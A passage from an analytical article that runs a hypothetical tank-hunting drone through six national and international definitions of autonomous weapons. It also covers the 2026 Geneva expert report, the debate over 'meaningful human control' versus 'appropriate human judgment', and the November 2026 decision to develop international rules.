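The Red Cross also holds that armed forces may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. If that is right, and Sari is right about the timing, the drone would have to wait after finding each tank until a person had checked it. Sari does not go that far. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and singling out the object. He then asks which of these steps an operator can complete and which the weapon would have to perform.

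### Britain, China and Russia

British military doctrine published in 2017 defined "autonomous" much more strictly, reserving the word for a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". In Geneva the following year, Britain distinguished detecting a target from selecting one. According to Sari, Britain argued that a system such as Phalanx can detect a target using parameters its controller has specified, but can't both detect and select one through its own reasoning.

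The tank drone also works from parameters that a person specified, so by this argument it only detects tanks. It doesn't understand why the commander wants them destroyed, and it would keep attacking them if the war ended halfway through the hour. The British definition of autonomy depends on how sophisticated the machine is, and hardly any weapon in service would meet it, however little its operators knew about what it was going to hit.

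China's 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The tank drone lacks at least two of these, since it attacks only one kind of object and its software need not learn during the flight. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, because they could neither aim it nor call it off, so a ban on such weapons would restrict China very little.

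In 2022 China applied these five characteristics to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described a second group as "acceptable". Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time, which makes this a human on the loop. With a working radio link, the tank drone might qualify as acceptable. Without one, nobody could suspend it, so it would not be acceptable, but it would not be unacceptable either, since it would still look only for tanks.

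In its papers, Russia defines these weapons as unmanned technical means, "other than ordnance", that carry out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. If the tank drone dives into its target and explodes, Russia could call it a munition and exclude it. If the drone fires missiles and flies home, the definition might cover it, unless Russia argued that an operator who set the square and the hour had been involved. Two drones that hunt the same tanks with the same software could therefore be classified differently because one of them blows itself up. Russia could exclude its own V2U, which reportedly picks its own targets, for this reason.

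Russia has also resisted any common rule on what people must do. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks in September 2026, records Russia's statement that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves.

### The wording agreed in Geneva

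The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a Group of Governmental Experts to find common ground. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus, so Britain, China, Russia and the United States all accepted it or chose not to block it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the central description in paragraph 25. It covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill someone by doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

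Delegates had argued for nearly two years about whether "identify" belonged in the list. Some saw it as a distinct stage of targeting. Others worried about a loophole, because a government could say that people had identified the tanks by choosing which model of tank to target, and that its drone therefore didn't do all three things by itself. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) restored "identify" and closed the loophole with a clause under which a weapon still counts even if people set its target parameters.

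That clause alarmed delegations who thought it might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, much as Gubrud's test does. In March 2026 the drafters added an exclusion for attacks in which a person chooses the specific target. By June they had extended the exclusion to attacks in which a person chooses a group of targets, which left open whether "all tanks of this model" counted as a group.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, answered this on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, he said for the record that a specific group means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A weapon is still covered if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects which of them to attack. Nobody at that session objected. The tank drone therefore fits the Geneva description,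 but it would not if the commander had sent it to attack one formation that a scout had seen. The Pentagon's 2023 text makes almost the same distinction.

The chair also said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot could be covered because shooting down an aircraft can kill its crew, even though the Army bought it to defend against aircraft and missiles and not to kill people as such. This explanation is harder to follow when applied to the exclusion, because what people decided before a particular attack is part of how a weapon is used, not what it can do. The same drone seems to be covered if it is ordered to attack a model of tank but excluded if it is ordered to attack a formation. The wording is therefore easier to apply to one attack than to a drone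 in storage.

Sari also worries about the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that only helps. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the part that finds a target may change from one attack to the next.

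The looser phrase has the advantage of covering a server that picks out a vehicle and sends a simple drone to hit it, an arrangement that Bondar and Mande think the Pentagon's directive may not cover. But it could also cover a surveillance satellite that might one day pass data to such a drone. Governments might then have to review the satellite under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. Sari finds it unclear whether the delegates intended this.

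### One drone under six definitions

| Definition | What draws the line | The tank drone |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Whether a person chose the specific target | Autonomous |
| Britain, 2017–18 | Whether the machine understands intent and reasons for itself | Not autonomous |
| China, 2018 | Five characteristics, including that nobody can stop it | Not autonomous |
| Russia | Whether an operator is involved, and whether the machine is ordnance | Outside if expendable, arguable if reusable |
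| Geneva group, 2026 | Whether the attackers determined the specific target or group | Autonomous |
| Pentagon, 2023 | Whether an operator selected the target or specific group | Autonomous |

The drone would not count as autonomous under any of the six definitions in the table if it had to show each tank to an operator and wait for approval before attacking, with no way to skip that step. The same is true of any weapon that must get an operator's approval before each attack. Every definition also excludes at least some weapons that fly on to their targets without stopping, so a weapon can fall outside the category without this requirement.

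Britain's older position is now hard to reconcile with the Geneva text. At the preparatory talks, Britain "warmly" welcomed a report whose description covers the tank drone. This commits Britain to little, since the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation and governments can still argue for a narrower one when they negotiate rules.

### Meaningful human control

Classifying the drone doesn't settle whether anyone may use it. In 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on reviewing weapons, asked governments to require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group thought most people would reject a machine that applies force with no human control. It thought they would also reject empty control, such as a person pressing "fire" when a computer prompts them, and it used "meaningful" to describe what is missing in that case.

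Heather Roff, a political theorist who developed the idea with Article 36, objects that the term "loop" hides the problem because it describes where a person stands in relation to a machine, usually during a single attack. In her 2014 article *The Strategic Robot Problem*, she argued that the debate should look at the whole targeting process, in which commanders set objectives and their staff turn them into targets. For the tank drone, somebody decided that only the enemy uses this model of tank, that few civilians live in the square and that conditions won't change much in an hour. An operator watching the drone's camera might be "on the loop" without knowing these assumptions or being able to tell whether they were still true.

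Horowitz counts the commander's earlier decision as human judgement and sees less need for a person at the final step. Roff sees the earlier decisions as additional points where control can fail.

Her objection holds against the bare phrase "human in the loop", but it is weaker once somebody specifies the function and the default. Whether a drone attacks when nobody answers is a narrow question, but a tester can settle it in an afternoon. No test that short could show whether a commander understood a hundred square kilometres of countryside. Somebody who wants meaningful control would still want the narrow question answered, because good information is of little use to an operator who can't act on it.

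In a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and users who have accurate information about the outcome they seek, the weapon and the place. People must also be able to act and intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable. The tank drone might meet these requirements fairly well in an empty desert, with a fresh reconnaissance report and a seeker that rarely mistakes a tractor for a tank. It would meet them badly over a town, even with the same software and orders. If it had no radio, nobody could intervene in either place, though the one-hour limit would restrict how long a mistake could last.

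Scharre objects that even the catapult would fail ICRAC's minimum standards. The same objection could be made against any strict standard of control. He thinks critics often compare future weapons with an idealised control that soldiers in real wars have never had.

One reply is that a standard can depend on how long the operator's knowledge has to stay accurate. A catapult's stone lands within seconds and roughly where the crew aimed it, so what they knew when they released it is still true when it hits. The tank drone's commander has to be right about a much larger area for an hour. A rule that required more control as the area and time increased would allow the catapult and most homing missiles but still restrict the drone.

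Another reply is that long use doesn't prove that people had enough control over a weapon. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most countries banned them by treaty in 1997. Scharre could fairly answer that the ban covered one weapon with a known record of killing civilians, and that negotiators should make such decisions openly rather than through a vague word. That seems a good reason to define "meaningful" carefully, but it isn't a reason to drop the standard. Scharre and Horowitz themselves proposed a version that homing missiles can meet, based on informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators.

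The phrase "meaningful human control" has lasted despite its vagueness. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, the ICRC urged governments to act without delay to keep "meaningful human control" over force.

### Judgement instead of control

The United States prefers the phrase in its directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, it explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even between functions of the same weapon, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

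The same paper argued that judgement was preferable to control because an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, if all he did was press a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. Article 36 used the same example to argue for meaningful control.

The American standard and Roff and Moyes's list could give different results for the tank drone. Its commander may have studied the square for days and decided that the attack was lawful and worth making. If the drone has no radio, the commander has no control over it after launch, but has already exercised a good deal of judgement. That could be enough under the American standard, but the attack would lack one item on Roff and Moyes's list, the ability to intervene in time.

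The drawback of "appropriate" is that the armed force using the weapon usually decides what is appropriate. An outsider could show that an officer had approved 500 strikes by reflex, and could cite the American paper's example against her. It would be much harder to show that a commander had exercised too little judgement before launch, because no text specifies how much the commander had to know.

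The Geneva drafts have tried to combine judgement and control. The December 2025 version used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had struggled to agree on what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that at informal talks early in 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that didn't allow for it. By September delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". In the newer phrase, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A government might argue that limits built into the software count as control, although the change may only be a compromise over word order.

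### What the September text requires of a person

When the chair presented the report to the United Nations preparatory meeting, he said that it required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that it specified how people exercise them. He did not mention approval before each attack, and the structure of the text makes such a requirement unlikely. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, Switzerland described the draft as prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and regulating others. Under paragraph 25, a weapon that needed approval for each target would not be an autonomous weapon, so a rule requiring approval would ban all autonomous weapons and leave none to regulate.

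The drafts did include a rule closer to requiring a pause. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, responded to a draft under which only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission parameters, and people had to be able to deactivate it. The tank drone would then have to stop or request human input before searching a second square or continuing for another hour. But it could still attack every matching tank in the first square without human input, so the rule resembles the clause on limits of time and area in the Pentagon's directive.

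Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) doesn't prevent autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". It added that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair agreed to put the statement on the record. This is one government's interpretation, but it shows that a state can join the consensus while reading the text as requiring little.

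The negotiators settled the paragraphs on the human role in informal talks on the last two days. The chair had already deleted another paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The South Korean magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Hankyoreh 21, 2026) reported that wording on human control and protection had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the text did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

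### The November decision

At the convention's review conference on 21 November, governments responded to the report by agreeing to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text.

This goes further than another round of discussion, which Austria had said would solve nothing. But governments left open whether the rules will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The Red Cross wants a binding instrument and had published a working paper in August on what it should contain (ICRC,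 2026).

The definition is also still open. Paragraph 25 is the obvious starting point because no delegation blocked it the first time, but Türkiye stressed that it is descriptive and doesn't prejudge later understandings. Because the convention works by consensus, China or Russia could bring back a narrower definition and refuse to agree to any other. The tank drone would be one of the first weapons excluded under a narrower definition.

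A government that wants a person to approve the attack on each tank will have to propose that as a separate rule. The proposal would need to specify which targets it covers and what the drone does when nobody answers, and it would probably need an exception for defences against incoming missiles. It would also have to be acceptable to Russia, which thinks each state should choose its own form of control, and to the United States, whose directive allows the tank drone if senior officials approve it.
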